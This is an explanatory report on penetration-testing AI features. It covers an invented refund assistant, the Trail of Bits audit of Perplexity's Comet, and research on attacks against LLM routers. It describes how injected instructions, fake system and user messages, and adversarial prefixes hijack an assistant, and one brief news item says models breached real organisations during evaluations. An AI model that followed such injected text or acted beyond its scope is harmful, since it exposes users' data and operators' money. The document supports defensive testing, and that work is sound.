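# Testing the security of AI features: routing decisions, workflow gates and feedback loops

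## What is an AI feature made of, and what does its tester look for?

An AI feature is a part of a released product whose behaviour depends on a language model, together with the code, data and services around it. A common example is the support chat on a shop's website. Companies test the security of these features much as they have long tested other software, by paying people to attack them. The US standards body NIST defines a penetration test as one in which assessors, typically working under specific constraints, try to get around or defeat a system's security features. The assessors then report what they managed to do, so that the owner can fix the weaknesses before a real attacker finds them.

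An AI feature gives these assessors something new to attack. In older software, programmers wrote rules that determined which component handled a request, whether a process could move to its next stage and what the system hid from users. In many current products, a language model makes some of those decisions based on text that comes partly from strangers.

### The parts

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and adding it to the sequence. Its context is all the text, from any source, that it reads before producing its next output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the descriptions of available tools and any outside data as parts of the context.

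A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as one that issues a refund. The model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary code runs the function, and the result goes back into the context. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to finish a task. Developers differ on what counts as an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers because the model in them does not control the course of the work. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* contrasts agents with "workflows", in which the developer's code sets the path. The distinction matters to a tester because it affects what hostile text can change. In a workflow, hostile text can corrupt the output of a step, or change which branch the code takes if the model makes that choice, but it cannot reorder steps that the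 code has fixed. An agent chooses its own steps, so hostile text can change those too.

Some components only send work onward. A model router decides which of several models answers a request. Microsoft sells one that is a trained language model. It analyses each prompt for complexity, task type and other attributes, then selects an underlying model. An orchestrator decides which agent or tool acts next, and it too is often a language model. According to Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026), most multi-agent systems begin with such a component, which receives the request, picks a specialist and forwards the conversation. Microsoft calls it a "router agent", but it is an orchestrator because it picks an agent, not a model.

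A gate is a condition that must be met before a process can move to its next stage. Anthropic uses the word for a check in code between two calls to a model, such as one that tests whether an outline meets certain criteria before the model writes the full document. A manager's signature can also be a gate. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has safety checks, called guardrails, that look like gates but by default run at the same time as the agent and raise an error if they find a violation. A tester therefore has to find out whether the agent can act before the check has finished.

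A feedback loop is a path by which a system's use changes its later behaviour, through memory, stored documents or retraining. Memory is the simplest form: an agent writes notes to storage outside its context and reads them later. Retraining is slower. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a model launched in August 2025, describes a model router that the company trained continuously on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. This made the router part of a feedback loop. ChatGPT no longer works this way by default. The Decoder reported that many users had found the routing opaque and that automatic switching had become an optional setting.

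Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces it to how developers assemble prompts. They join their own instructions and untrusted content into one text, then treat the response as if a robust boundary separated the two. But the model predicts each token from all the text before it, without enforcing any such boundary, so a command inside a document can influence the prediction just as the developer's command can.

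In David C's example, a recruiting system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no direct access to the recruiter's system, and the hostile text reaches the model in content it reads. Poisoning is when an attacker places such text, or any other data, in a feedback loop so that the system's later behaviour serves the attacker.

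Security engineers use an older term, "confused deputy", for a related flaw in which an outsider tricks a component with higher privileges into acting on the outsider's behalf. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" one and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. Training a model to give priority to its instructions, or marking outside text as data, lowers the chance that an attack works. Blocking known attack phrases helps less, because an attacker can always reword the attack. If an attack works, the worst outcome is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C therefore relies more on rules enforced by ordinary code, which the model cannot override, than on rules written in the model's instructions.

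### An invented refund assistant

From here on, this report uses the example of an invented shop that runs a customer support assistant. An orchestrator sends each message to a product agent, an order agent or a refund agent, and a model router chooses between a small, cheap model and a larger one. A refund needs an identity check, an eligibility check and, above $200, a manager's approval. The assistant keeps memories of its customers, collects their ratings and adds closed tickets to the knowledge base that its agents search for answers.

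The design is ordinary. OpenAI's guide describes a "triage" agent that passes customers to technical support, sales or order management, and gives the order management agent a tool for starting refunds. The same guide lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. *Orchestration and handoffs*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, uses a triage agent that hands over to separate billing and refund agents as its worked example.

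Suppose a customer writes that the espresso machine she bought three weeks ago for $260 leaks, and that she wants her money back.

| Step | What happens | What decides | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model router rates the message as simple or hard and picks a model | A trained model | Routing |
| 2 | The orchestrator reads the message and any memories of this customer, and hands the conversation to the refund agent | A language model | Routing |
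| 3 | The refund agent calls the tool that looks up her order | A language model | Routing |
| 4 | The shop emails her a code, and software compares it with what she types back | Ordinary code | Gate |
| 5 | The refund agent compares her account of the fault with the returns policy | A language model | Gate |
| 6 | Software finds that $260 is above the limit and asks a manager, who reads the agent's summary and approves | Ordinary code, then a person | Gate |
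| 7 | The refund agent calls the refund tool, and the money goes out | A language model | Routing |
| 8 | The assistant saves a note about her for later conversations | A language model | Feedback |
| 9 | She rates the conversation, and the shop keeps the rating for the next round of training | The customer | Feedback |
| 10 | Software copies the closed ticket into the knowledge base | Ordinary code | Feedback |

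A trained model makes six of these ten decisions, and the context for most of them includes the customer's own words. An assessment starts with a list like this, though the tester of a real product usually has to reconstruct it.

The most important fact for protecting the money is whether the refund tool's code enforces the three conditions, and step 7 doesn't show this. If the tool pays whenever the refund agent calls it, the conditions exist only as sentences in the agent's instructions, and a customer who can persuade the agent to ignore them gets paid. If the tool's code looks up the recorded result of each check and refuses to pay when one is missing, the same customer fails at step 7, however thoroughly her message has misled the agent. This still leaves a weakness, because the eligibility check at step 5 is a model's judgement about text the customer wrote, and the tool can confirm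 only that the refund agent recorded a "yes", not that the "yes" was right.

The person in step 6 can also be a weak check. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that sending every action to human review produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends pausing only high-risk actions and giving reviewers enough context to judge them. The shop's $200 limit follows the first recommendation, but the manager reads only the refund agent's summary, so a message that misleads the agent can mislead the manager too.

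Any failure at steps 8 to 10 isn't visible during the conversation. If the customer's text has put something false into the knowledge base, the damage appears later, perhaps in an answer to somebody else, so a tester who looks only at the assistant's immediate reply will miss it.

### Where the list of weak points comes from

The division into routing, gates and feedback comes from *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture*, a 2026 blog post by the security company Rapid7, last updated in July. Rapid7's red team, which attacks systems with permission in order to find their weaknesses, had spent a year building a set of agents that carries out penetration tests, from agreeing the scope to writing the report. An orchestrator assesses how far the job has got and sends work to specialist agents for enumeration (listing what there is to attack), code review,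 dynamic testing (probing the running software) and reporting, but does no testing itself. The team based the order of work on the to-do lists its testers had kept during real engagements.

Work on those lists sometimes had to return to an earlier phase. For example, code review may turn up an entry point that enumeration missed, and then someone has to enumerate again. Rapid7 therefore gave the orchestrator a routing table with "progression gates", which are criteria the job must meet before it advances, and "feedback triggers", which send the job back to an earlier phase when useful new information appears.

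The team writes that building this taught it how prompt injection can spread between agents and how trust boundaries blur when one agent's output becomes another's input. It also learned how indirect manipulation can get around guardrails, and what happens when limits on scope depend on a model following instructions. The team says it now applies these lessons when testing Rapid7's own AI products, looking for routing decisions an attacker could subvert, gates they could skip or feedback loops they could poison.

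The invented shop illustrates the first of those lessons. When one agent hands a task to another in OpenAI's toolkit, the latest state of the conversation is passed on too. A hostile sentence that the orchestrator merely passed on therefore enters the context of the refund agent, which has the refund tool.

Rapid7 uses "feedback" more narrowly than testers need to. Its feedback trigger sends one job back to an earlier phase, and the effect may not last beyond that job. The loops in the shop's assistant run through memory, the knowledge base and retraining, and can affect customers who arrive months later. In each loop, something the system produced or collected at one point becomes its input at another, often with no record of who first wrote it.

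The post gives no test results for Rapid7's own AI products. It doesn't report how many flaws were found or what share of attacks succeeded, and it doesn't describe a single case. It is the testimony of one experienced team at a company that sells security services. That seems a good enough reason to look in these places, but it doesn't show how often a tester will find anything there.

### Testing a feature, testing with AI and evaluating a model

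Rapid7's work also shows how easily people confuse testing AI features with two related activities, because the company does all three and their vocabulary overlaps.

Using AI to test ordinary software is a related but separate activity. The AI does the attacking, and the target may contain no language model. Rapid7, for example, ran its system of agents with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model to which it had early access through Project Glasswing, a programme for security companies. Rapid7 reports "exceptional results" in vulnerability analysis but gives no figures. Google recommends something similar, a red-teaming agent that simulates the tools and techniques real attackers are developing. Such an agent could be used to attack the refund assistant, but its success at finding flaws in other software would not show how well the assistant itself is defended.

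The other practice close to feature testing is evaluating a model on its own. In an account of its Glasswing work, Rapid7 describes measuring frontier models on vulnerability discovery and exploitation tasks to learn where they perform well or poorly. Other evaluations measure how readily a model follows injected instructions. These are closer to feature testing and easily confused with it, but they may not test a system's real controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes in its review of PyRIT, a toolkit for automated attacks on AI systems, that any memory, roles or permissions in a PyRIT-based test are simulated and that no real system control enforces them. The AI Testing Guide from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, has separate chapters on testing the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data.

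A laboratory test of the model alone can overstate or understate the shop's risk. A model that obeys injected instructions in the test may do no harm if the refund tool checks every condition itself. But if the tool pays on request and an attacker can keep trying, the shop may lose money even with a model that resists nearly all such instructions. To measure that risk, the tester has to attack the assembled assistant, with the tools and permissions it has in use.

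## How is an assessment carried out?

An assessment follows roughly the same order as any other penetration test. The tester agrees a scope with the owner, maps the system, decides what to attack, attacks it, proves the effect and reports it. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an online guide, also begins with objectives and scope, followed by an understanding of the system and a list of threats. For an AI feature, the tester also lists the decisions the system makes and derives most of the tests from that list.

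### Agreeing the scope

Schellman sells penetration tests, and its *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) tells owners to ask what the worst outcome of their own use of AI would be. Owner and tester then look for ways to simulate it. For the invented shop, the worst outcomes are probably a refund to someone who isn't owed one, one customer's order details shown to another, and a false answer that reaches many customers. Schellman also wants testers to go beyond identifying a weakness and show its full impact, but only within the agreed scope.

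The written permission has to address companies that aren't party to the agreement. The refund assistant may depend on a model provider, a payment processor and an email service, and the shop can't give permission to attack any of them. Schellman notes that established model providers secure their own endpoints. The shop still has to protect the keys its software uses to reach the provider, handle the model's output safely and keep logs that would reveal a bill rising out of control.

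The permission should also specify which accounts and orders the tester may use, how much money may move and whom to call if something goes wrong. The owner and the tester need to decide whether to tell the managers who approve refunds about the test, because a manager who has been warned will probably read the summaries more carefully than usual.

Scope needs stronger protection when AI agents do some of the testing. Rapid7's system checks every action against the authorised scope before executing it, and reports anything it discovers outside that scope without probing it. It classes each proposed test of running software as non-destructive, destructive or ambiguous, and in the current deployment every such test needs a person's approval. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, which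 is a strong reason to enforce scope in code.

### The decision table

Next, the tester maps the components and marks every point where text passes from one to another. For a large product, it helps to do this one part at a time. Rapid7 found that giving its agents a whole engagement at once produced shallow, scattered results, so it now splits the scope into components or feature areas and runs the full process on each one separately.

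The next step is to turn the map into a table with one row for each decision. The table below is for the refund assistant. A classifier, mentioned in the second column, is a model that sorts input into fixed categories.

| Decision | Who or what decides | What the decision reads | Who can write that text | What stops the harm if the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which model answers | Classifier | The message | Customer | The tools' own checks, which are the same for both models |
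| 2. Which agent takes over | Language model | The message and memories of this customer | Customer, now and in earlier conversations | The tools' own checks, if they have any |
| 3. Which order to look up | Language model | The conversation | Customer | A rule in the lookup tool limiting it to the customer's own orders, if there is one |
| 4. Whether the customer has proved her identity | Code | The code she types | Customer | Nothing later in the process |
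| 5. Whether the fault qualifies for a refund | Language model | Her account of the fault and the returns policy | Customer; shop staff | A manager, but only above $200 |
| 6a. Whether the refund needs approval | Code | The amount | The order system, or the refund agent if it supplies the figure | Nothing later in the process |
| 6b. Whether to approve it | Manager | The refund agent's summary | The refund agent, working from the customer's text | Nothing later in the process |
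| 7. Whether to call the refund tool | Language model | The whole conversation | Customer | The refund tool's own checks, if it has any |
| 8. What to remember | Language model | The conversation | Customer | Nothing during this conversation |
| 9. What rating to give | Customer | The conversation | Customer and assistant | Screening before training, if the shop does any |
| 10. Which tickets enter the knowledge base | Code | The ticket's status | Whoever can close a ticket | A review of the ticket's text, if there is one |

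The tester has to settle the entries containing "if" first. The table also shows problems that a description of the refund process can hide. The order lookup happens before the identity check, so unless the customer has already signed in, only a rule in the lookup tool keeps one customer from seeing another's order. In the last row, ordinary code makes the decision, but it reads only the ticket's status and copies the text without examining it, so a customer's false statement can enter the knowledge base even when the code works as written.

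### From the table to the tests

A decision deserves early testing when it is based on text a stranger can write and no later safeguard reliably stops the harm. Its priority also depends on how large the harm would be, whether it would last, and whether it would affect other people.

An assessment of the refund assistant starts with the call to the refund tool, because the seriousness of the other weaknesses depends on whether the tool's code enforces the three conditions.

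The next step is to test the eligibility decision. No person reviews refunds below $200, so a wrong "yes" leads to payment even if the tool confirms that every required check took place. An attacker might therefore prefer four refunds of $190 to one of $760. A customer who lies about a leak could also fool a human clerk, so a more informative test is to seek a "yes" for an order that the policy plainly excludes, such as one placed two years ago.

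The tester should examine the copying of closed tickets before the saving of memories, because a false ticket can affect other customers. The order lookup also belongs near the top, since it could expose personal data. The choice of model can wait, as long as the tools apply the same checks to both models. The tester should revise these priorities as results come in. For instance, if the refund tool pays on request, testing the orchestrator's choice of agent becomes more urgent.

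Each test needs a starting state, a position for the attacker and a result that should be impossible. To test the refund tool, the tester might create a $260 order on a test account that has passed the identity and eligibility checks but has no manager's approval. The tester then writes to the assistant as the customer. The result that should be impossible is a refund for that order with no approval on record. The tester should also put a legitimate request through every check to confirm that the assistant can issue refunds, because a broken payment connection would also prevent the forbidden one.

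### What the tester can see

A tester with only the public interface sees what a customer sees. This is enough to prove a serious weakness if, for example, a refund arrives on the tester's card for an order that doesn't qualify. It is much less useful when an attack fails, because the same refusal can appear on the screen whether the orchestrator sent the message to the wrong agent, the refund agent ignored the hostile text, or the tool blocked the payment.

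Execution logs record what each model read and wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. The tester can use them to distinguish between the three explanations. If the tool refused, the shop has some evidence that its code protects the money. If the refund agent ignored the text, a different wording might still work. The logs also show the summary the manager saw and the memory the assistant saved. They cover only what happened during the test, so they may not show a rare exception to the approval rule.

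With the source code and prompts, the tester can look for that exception directly. They can see whether the refund function looks up the manager's approval, and whether another function, perhaps one that issues vouchers, can pay out the same money without a check. In a test environment, the tester can also call the refund function without the approval, bypassing the language model. A single call can show whether the function enforces the approval, which many conversations with the model might not settle.

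Some tests are hardly possible without this inside view. Huang (2025), the lead author of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, has testers begin one test by working out how an orchestrator uses its agents' answers, for example to update its memory or its plan. A customer cannot observe how the orchestrator uses those answers.

Reading the source code won't show how a model will respond to a particular message, and the deployed product may differ from the code the tester received. The most informative assessment therefore uses all three levels of access. The tester reads the code to learn what it enforces, checks the logs to see what the models did, and then attacks through the public interface to confirm that an ordinary customer could carry out the same attacks.

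### Proving the effect

A model's statement that it has issued a refund doesn't prove that it did. The model can write "your refund is on its way" without calling the refund tool, or call the tool and then tell the customer that it can't help. A tester who relies on the conversation alone can report a theft that never happened or miss a real one.

Testers confirm that an attack worked by checking the system's records. For a refund, the tester compares the ledger before and after the attack, looking for a new entry for the test order, and then checks whether the approval record is missing. Using a different order for each attempt shows which attack caused which entry. For a privacy failure, the proof might be another test customer's address in the reply, which the tester checks against the database because a model can invent a plausible address.

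It also helps to record how far each attack got. Hostile text may reach the refund agent without changing what it does. It may cause the agent to call the refund tool, which rejects the call. Or it may cause a payment. Only the last loses money, but a rejected call is still worth reporting because it means the shop depends entirely on the tool's code to block the payment.

### Testing on a copy

A tester can assess much of the refund process on the live product if they use their own accounts and orders, keep the amounts small and agree with the shop in advance how it will reverse the payments. The feedback loops need more care because a false statement in the shared knowledge base could reach a real customer within minutes, and a planted rating could remain in the training data long after the assessment ends.

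These tests should run on a copy of the assistant with its own memory store, knowledge base and training data. The tester fills the copy with invented customers and disconnects it from real email and payments. The easiest mistake is to leave a background job connected to the live system. For example, if the job that copies closed tickets still writes to the shop's real knowledge base, the test will put attack text there. Sending a harmless marked ticket through the whole loop first will show where the text ends up.

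The tester can then plant a false but recognisable statement, such as a 40-day returns period for an invented kettle, and close the ticket. After running the copying job, the tester asks about the kettle from a different account with no history. Asking the same question on an otherwise identical copy of the system without the planted ticket shows whether the ticket caused the answer. Finally, the tester deletes the ticket and asks again, because its text may survive in a search index or in a memory that an agent wrote after reading it. Huang's guide includes tests of this kind of recovery, such as checking whether the owner can restore a corrupted knowledge base to an earlier state.

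The copy should contain a realistic number of documents. If there are few others to choose from, the assistant will find the planted ticket more often than it would in the real shop. Even a good copy can't show how long a false statement would last in real use, where staff might notice and correct it.

### Reporting and retesting

A useful finding identifies the decision that went wrong, the position the attacker needed, the record that changed and the control that should have prevented it. It also includes the model and prompt versions, since changing either may change the result. The report should list decisions the tester didn't reach, so that the owner doesn't assume an untested gate is sound. A third-party summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists further measures, including the time taken to contain a weakness and the number of malicious actions that went undetected.

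The owner then needs to repeat the tests after fixing the weaknesses and after later changes. According to OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an open-source project for running such tests automatically, small changes to prompts, tool permissions, memory or approval flows can bring old weaknesses back without anyone noticing. An edit to the refund agent's instructions therefore calls for a retest of the refund assistant, even if the payment code hasn't changed.

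### An outside assessment of Perplexity's Comet

Published assessments of named AI products often leave out the method, but Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes its method in fairly full detail. Perplexity hired the security company to audit its Comet browser in April 2025, before launch. Comet's assistant can read web pages and the user's browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would.

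The testers began with a threat model, which describes what an attacker might want and how they could get it. They divided the product into two zones, the user's computer, which held cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. By tracing how the assistant's tools carried data between the zones, they found that a hostile web page might be able to use the assistant to reach accounts where the user was already logged in.

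The team built five exploits to make the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server. Each began when the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled. The exploits combined four techniques: hostile instructions presented as help with the summary, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake messages from the user. In one exploit, the page presented a fake abuse check and directed the assistant to a second page, which redirected it to Gmail. The assistant copied the emails and submitted them as part of the check.

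The emails' arrival on the testers' server proved that the exploit had worked. In another exploit, a fake "validator" reported the content as safe with 98% confidence while it collected the emails. Anyone who judged that test by the message, rather than by where the emails went, would have thought a security control was working.

In one exploit especially relevant to gates, a first page contained a fake user message authorising the assistant to share personal information with the attacker's site, and a second page used this permission to request the emails. The permission existed only as text in the assistant's context. A refund approval would be just as easy to fake if the refund agent looked for it in the conversation instead of the shop's records.

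Another exploit, a fake system warning, worked only because it contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. If the testers had tried the corrected version first, they could easily have concluded that the assistant could resist this kind of attack.

Trail of Bits recommends mapping trust boundaries before deployment, separating instructions from outside content, limiting the assistant's permissions, applying ordinary input controls and testing regularly against a library of injection techniques. The account shows that an attacker could steal the emails, but not how reliably, because it doesn't report the number of attempts or any success rates.

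Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says in the account that the work helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. But fixing the gaps one team finds doesn't rule out others. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, reported an indirect prompt injection in Comet after its release. Tom's Hardware describes how a command hidden in a Reddit post could take over a user's Perplexity account when the user asked for a summary of the page. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser, but their demonstration used the same ordinary request as the earlier audit.

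### What the public guides cover

Testers can draw on several public guides. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide, released on 28 May 2025, is the most detailed on agents and covers 12 categories of threat. Version 1 of OWASP's AI Testing Guide (2025), published on 26 November 2025, contains 32 tests. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), published in January 2025, covers the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and behaviour in use. OWASP has since released version 1.0 of a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* with an eight-phase method, so a team starting now should probably begin there.

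MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques and case studies, not a test procedure. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in the November 2025 version and says that version 5.4.0 added more techniques for agents in February 2026. MITRE (2026) reported in May that its Secure AI project had helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

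Testing guides cover routing unevenly. In Huang's guide, testers assign tasks that exceed an agent's permissions, send conflicting requests to the orchestrator and place instructions in an agent's reply to see whether the orchestrator changes its plan, but none of the guide's 12 categories is about a model router. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* has a section on risks from multi-agent systems. None of the 32 test titles in OWASP's AI Testing Guide mentions routing, and the closest tests are those of agents' behaviour limits and of boundaries between plugins.

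For gates, Huang's guide recommends requesting a sensitive operation and checking that the system enforces the approval process, such as a manager's authorisation. It also includes tests of what happens when a human reviewer responds late, and of whether an alert contains enough detail for the reviewer to act. Both tests would be useful for the manager in the refund assistant. None of the AI Testing Guide's test titles is about workflow stages, and the agent techniques that MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists for October don't include skipping a stage.

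All three cover feedback loops better. Huang's guide includes false entries in a knowledge base, hostile memories that persist between sessions and systems that retrain on their own output. The AI Testing Guide has separate tests for poisoned training sets and poisoned fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). ATLAS lists poisoning of an agent's memory and of a conversation thread. Zenity, the security company that helped write these entries, says this can persistently change an agent's behaviour.

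Huang's guide deliberately leaves out threat modelling, risk ranking, conventional application testing and detailed fixes, and it describes some of its methods as emerging practice, not established standards. The AI Exchange also leaves conventional penetration testing to other guides, although Schellman points out that ordinary web weaknesses still matter when a company adds AI to an existing application. A team testing the refund assistant could therefore take most of its loop tests from Huang's guide and adapt the approval tests, but it would still have to write its own decision table and model router tests.

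## Can an attacker choose which model answers?

In published tests, attackers could often send a request to the more expensive of two models by putting a short string of nonsense in front of it. Forcing a request to the cheaper model was harder but worked well against some routers. The choice of model was a low priority for the refund assistant, but it becomes more urgent if a larger bill would hurt the shop or the cheaper model is easier to mislead.

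### How a model router decides

A typical router has a scoring function S, which turns a request x into a number, and a threshold τ. If S(x) is below τ, the cheaper "weak" model answers, and otherwise the "strong" one does. The score usually estimates how hard the request is, or how likely the strong model is to give the better answer. (A mixture-of-experts model also contains a router, which Fei, He and colleagues (2026), in *MISROUTER*, attacked through crafted input, but that one chooses between parts of a single model.)

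Suppose the shop sets τ at 0.60, and an answer costs 0.1 cents from the small model and 2 cents from the large one. "Where is my parcel?" scores 0.15 and goes to the small model, while the message about the leaking espresso machine scores 0.72 and goes to the large one. If 200 of the day's 1,000 messages score 0.60 or more, the shop pays $4.80, compared with $20 if it sent everything to the large model. An attacker who can raise the parcel question's score above 0.60 makes that answer 20 times as expensive.

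*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) says a system has "LLM control plane integrity" if hostile requests can't subvert its decisions about which models to use. In networking, the control plane is the part that decides where traffic goes. To make this property testable, the developer states a policy, such as "at most a fraction ε of requests reach the strong model". If ε is 0.2, the shop just meets this limit on an ordinary day, when 200 of its 1,000 requests reach the strong model. If one customer then sends 200 more messages that all reach that model, the fraction rises to 400/1,200, or 33%, which violates the policy.

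The attacker may only want to run up the operator's bill, in which case the answers don't matter. Or they may want strong answers at a weak model's price. If an application charges X per question and buying the same answer directly from the strong model costs Y, each rerouted question saves the attacker Y − X. The second attack is harder because the altered request still has to produce a good answer.

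Developers choose the threshold τ by scoring a sample of requests and finding the value that sends the desired share to the strong model. That share holds only while new requests resemble the sample, so the threshold doesn't enforce the policy. When Shafran and colleagues set it using general chat questions, about 98% of the questions in two other test sets went to the strong model without any attack. A tester who finds the shop over budget therefore needs to rule out a change in what customers ask before blaming an attack. A counter in ordinary code could enforce the limit, but then an attacker could use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers with the small model.

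### What happened when researchers attacked routers

Shafran and colleagues tested four open-source routers, each set to send roughly half the questions to the strong model. In most of the tests, the strong model was Llama-3.1-8B and the weak model was a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B. The questions came from MT-Bench (open-ended), MMLU (multiple choice) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

The attack puts ten tokens in front of the question. To find them, a search program starts with ten identical tokens. It then picks a position at random, tries 32 replacements there and keeps the highest-scoring version, repeating these steps up to 100 times. Because the search scores the prefix on its own, the same prefix can be used for every question. Finding one took about half an hour against the slowest router.

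The table shows the results when the attacker could use the target router's scoring function. Each figure is the share of questions originally sent to the weak model that went to the strong model once the prefix was added, averaged over ten prefixes.

| Router | How it scores a question | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | Compares it with earlier questions whose better answer is known | 100% | 90% | 98% |
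| Matrix factorisation | Computes a learned score for each model on the question | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | A small language model predicts which answer will be better | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLM classifier | A larger language model rates the difficulty from 1 to 5 | 73% | 95% | 94% |

No question moved the other way, so the attacker could add the prefix to everything without guessing where each question would have gone.

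An outsider usually can't see the target router's scores, so the researchers built prefixes against one router and tested them on another. On average, the prefixes redirected to the strong model 57% of the MMLU questions that would have gone to the weak one, and 73% of such questions from GSM8K. The MMLU results ranged from 16% to 82% depending on the pair of routers, so an attacker can't count on any single prefix. Longer prefixes transferred better, with the average across all three test sets rising from 70% at ten tokens to 84% at fifty.

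The jumble of characters didn't make the answers worse, though some replies remarked on it before answering. On GSM8K, where the strong model was much better, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. The researchers report only 57% for the strong model alone, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the strong model, GSM8K scores rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. Scores on MT-Bench and MMLU barely changed in the main test because the two models were about equally good at those questions.

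The researchers also tried 40 of their prefixes on commercial routers, using the MT-Bench questions:

- On Unify, the prefixes moved between 79% and 91% of weak-bound questions on average, depending on which open-source router they had been built against. The cost of the 72 questions rose from $0.13 to between $0.21 and $0.23.
- NotDiamond held up better, with 15% to 21% moved, though it already sent 82% of unaltered questions to the strong model.
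- On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 prefixes sent every question to GPT-4o and the rest changed nothing. When a prefix worked, the cost rose from $0.03 to $0.25.
- They excluded a fourth router, Martian, because it seemed to ignore the list of models they gave it.

These tests date from around the end of 2024 and used models that are now old. They show that products on sale then had the weakness, but they are little evidence of whether the same companies' routers have it today.

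### Why asking for the strong model mostly failed

A simpler attack is to tell the router that the question is hard and needs the best model. Shafran and colleagues tried four wordings. Against the matrix factorisation router, none of them moved any questions to the strong model, and on GSM8K all four diverted every question that would have gone to the strong model to the weak one. Against the BERT router, a wording written by Gemini moved at least 98% of questions to the strong model on each test set, while one written by GPT-4o moved 46% on MT-Bench and none on the other two.

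The likely reason is that these routers score text rather than follow instructions. A request for the strong model changes the score only if its words happen to resemble those of hard questions, so one polite request that fails is weak evidence that a router is secure. Random text makes a better control. Ten randomly chosen tokens moved 97% of weak-bound MT-Bench questions to the strong model on the similarity router, but only 6% of MMLU questions on the matrix factorisation router. Without that comparison, a tester could credit a carefully designed attack with an effect that almost any added text would have had.

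### Why filtering odd-looking text didn't solve it

The prefixes look like gibberish, so a defender could try to detect them by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. This worked at first. For the similarity router on GSM8K, a filter based on the small model GPT-2 caught 97% of altered questions and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

Shafran and colleagues then changed the search to also favour prefixes with ordinary perplexity. The same filter at the same threshold caught nothing when tested on the prefix they examined in detail. The new prefixes were somewhat weaker but still moved 51% to 100% of weak-bound questions, depending on the router and test set.

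A capable model could also inspect or paraphrase every request before it is routed, but the shop would pay for that model each time, which works against the router's purpose of saving money. Paraphrasing may also make the answers worse. Another defence is to raise the threshold for customers whose messages reach the strong model unusually often. This costs little, but an attacker can get around it by opening new accounts. It would probably work better for the shop than for a public chatbot, because the shop could require a real order before giving anyone access to the strong model.

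### Worse answers and weaker safeguards

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three harms. The first is a higher bill. In the second, an attacker sends someone else's difficult question to the weak model, which makes the answer worse. In the third, an attacker sends their own harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, and again about half of requests went to each. Their main attack was Shafran and colleagues' search. On GSM8K, it moved between 86% and 99% of the questions bound for the weak model to the strong one. It also moved between 71% and 95% of the questions bound for the strong model to the weak one on three routers, but only 10% on the LLM classifier. With matrix factorisation, the share of correct answers fell from 38% to 15%. Shafran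 and colleagues had found the same pattern in a smaller test, where matrix factorisation was among the easiest routers to push towards the weak model and the LLM classifier was the hardest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the average success rate is above 80%, which fits the attacks on cost but not the other two.

The scenario in which the victim gets worse answers assumes that the attacker intercepts the victim's message and adds the prefix. An attacker who can rewrite the victim's messages has simpler ways to ruin the answers, so this seems the least convincing of the three threats as described.

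For the third harm, they used 250 harmful prompts, made from 50 questions asked directly and with four known jailbreaks (methods for getting a model to answer what it should refuse). GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them and Mixtral to 76%. Before any attack on the router, the combined systems gave harmful answers to between 40% and 45%. A simple weighted average explains most of this. If a share w of harmful requests reaches the weak model, the expected rate for the whole system is

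w × (weak model's rate) + (1 − w) × (strong model's rate).

When w is one half, the formula gives a harmful answer rate of 43%. The attack on the matrix factorisation router raised w to 96.2%. The formula then gives 73.5%, and Zhang and colleagues measured 73.4%. The other routers changed less, and with the LLM classifier the rate of harmful answers fell slightly.

Much of the danger exists even if no one attacks the router. A router that looks only at difficulty will send a short, simple, harmful request to the cheaper, weaker model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports the same problem with GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. Most of its harmful test prompts went to Mistral, which complied with all of them, including plain prompts that used no attack technique. GPT-4o refused all of the plain prompts but complied with 60% of those that used persuasion. The system's owner can fix this without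 changing the router, by giving the weaker model better safeguards or putting the same filter in front of both models.

### A detector for rerouting

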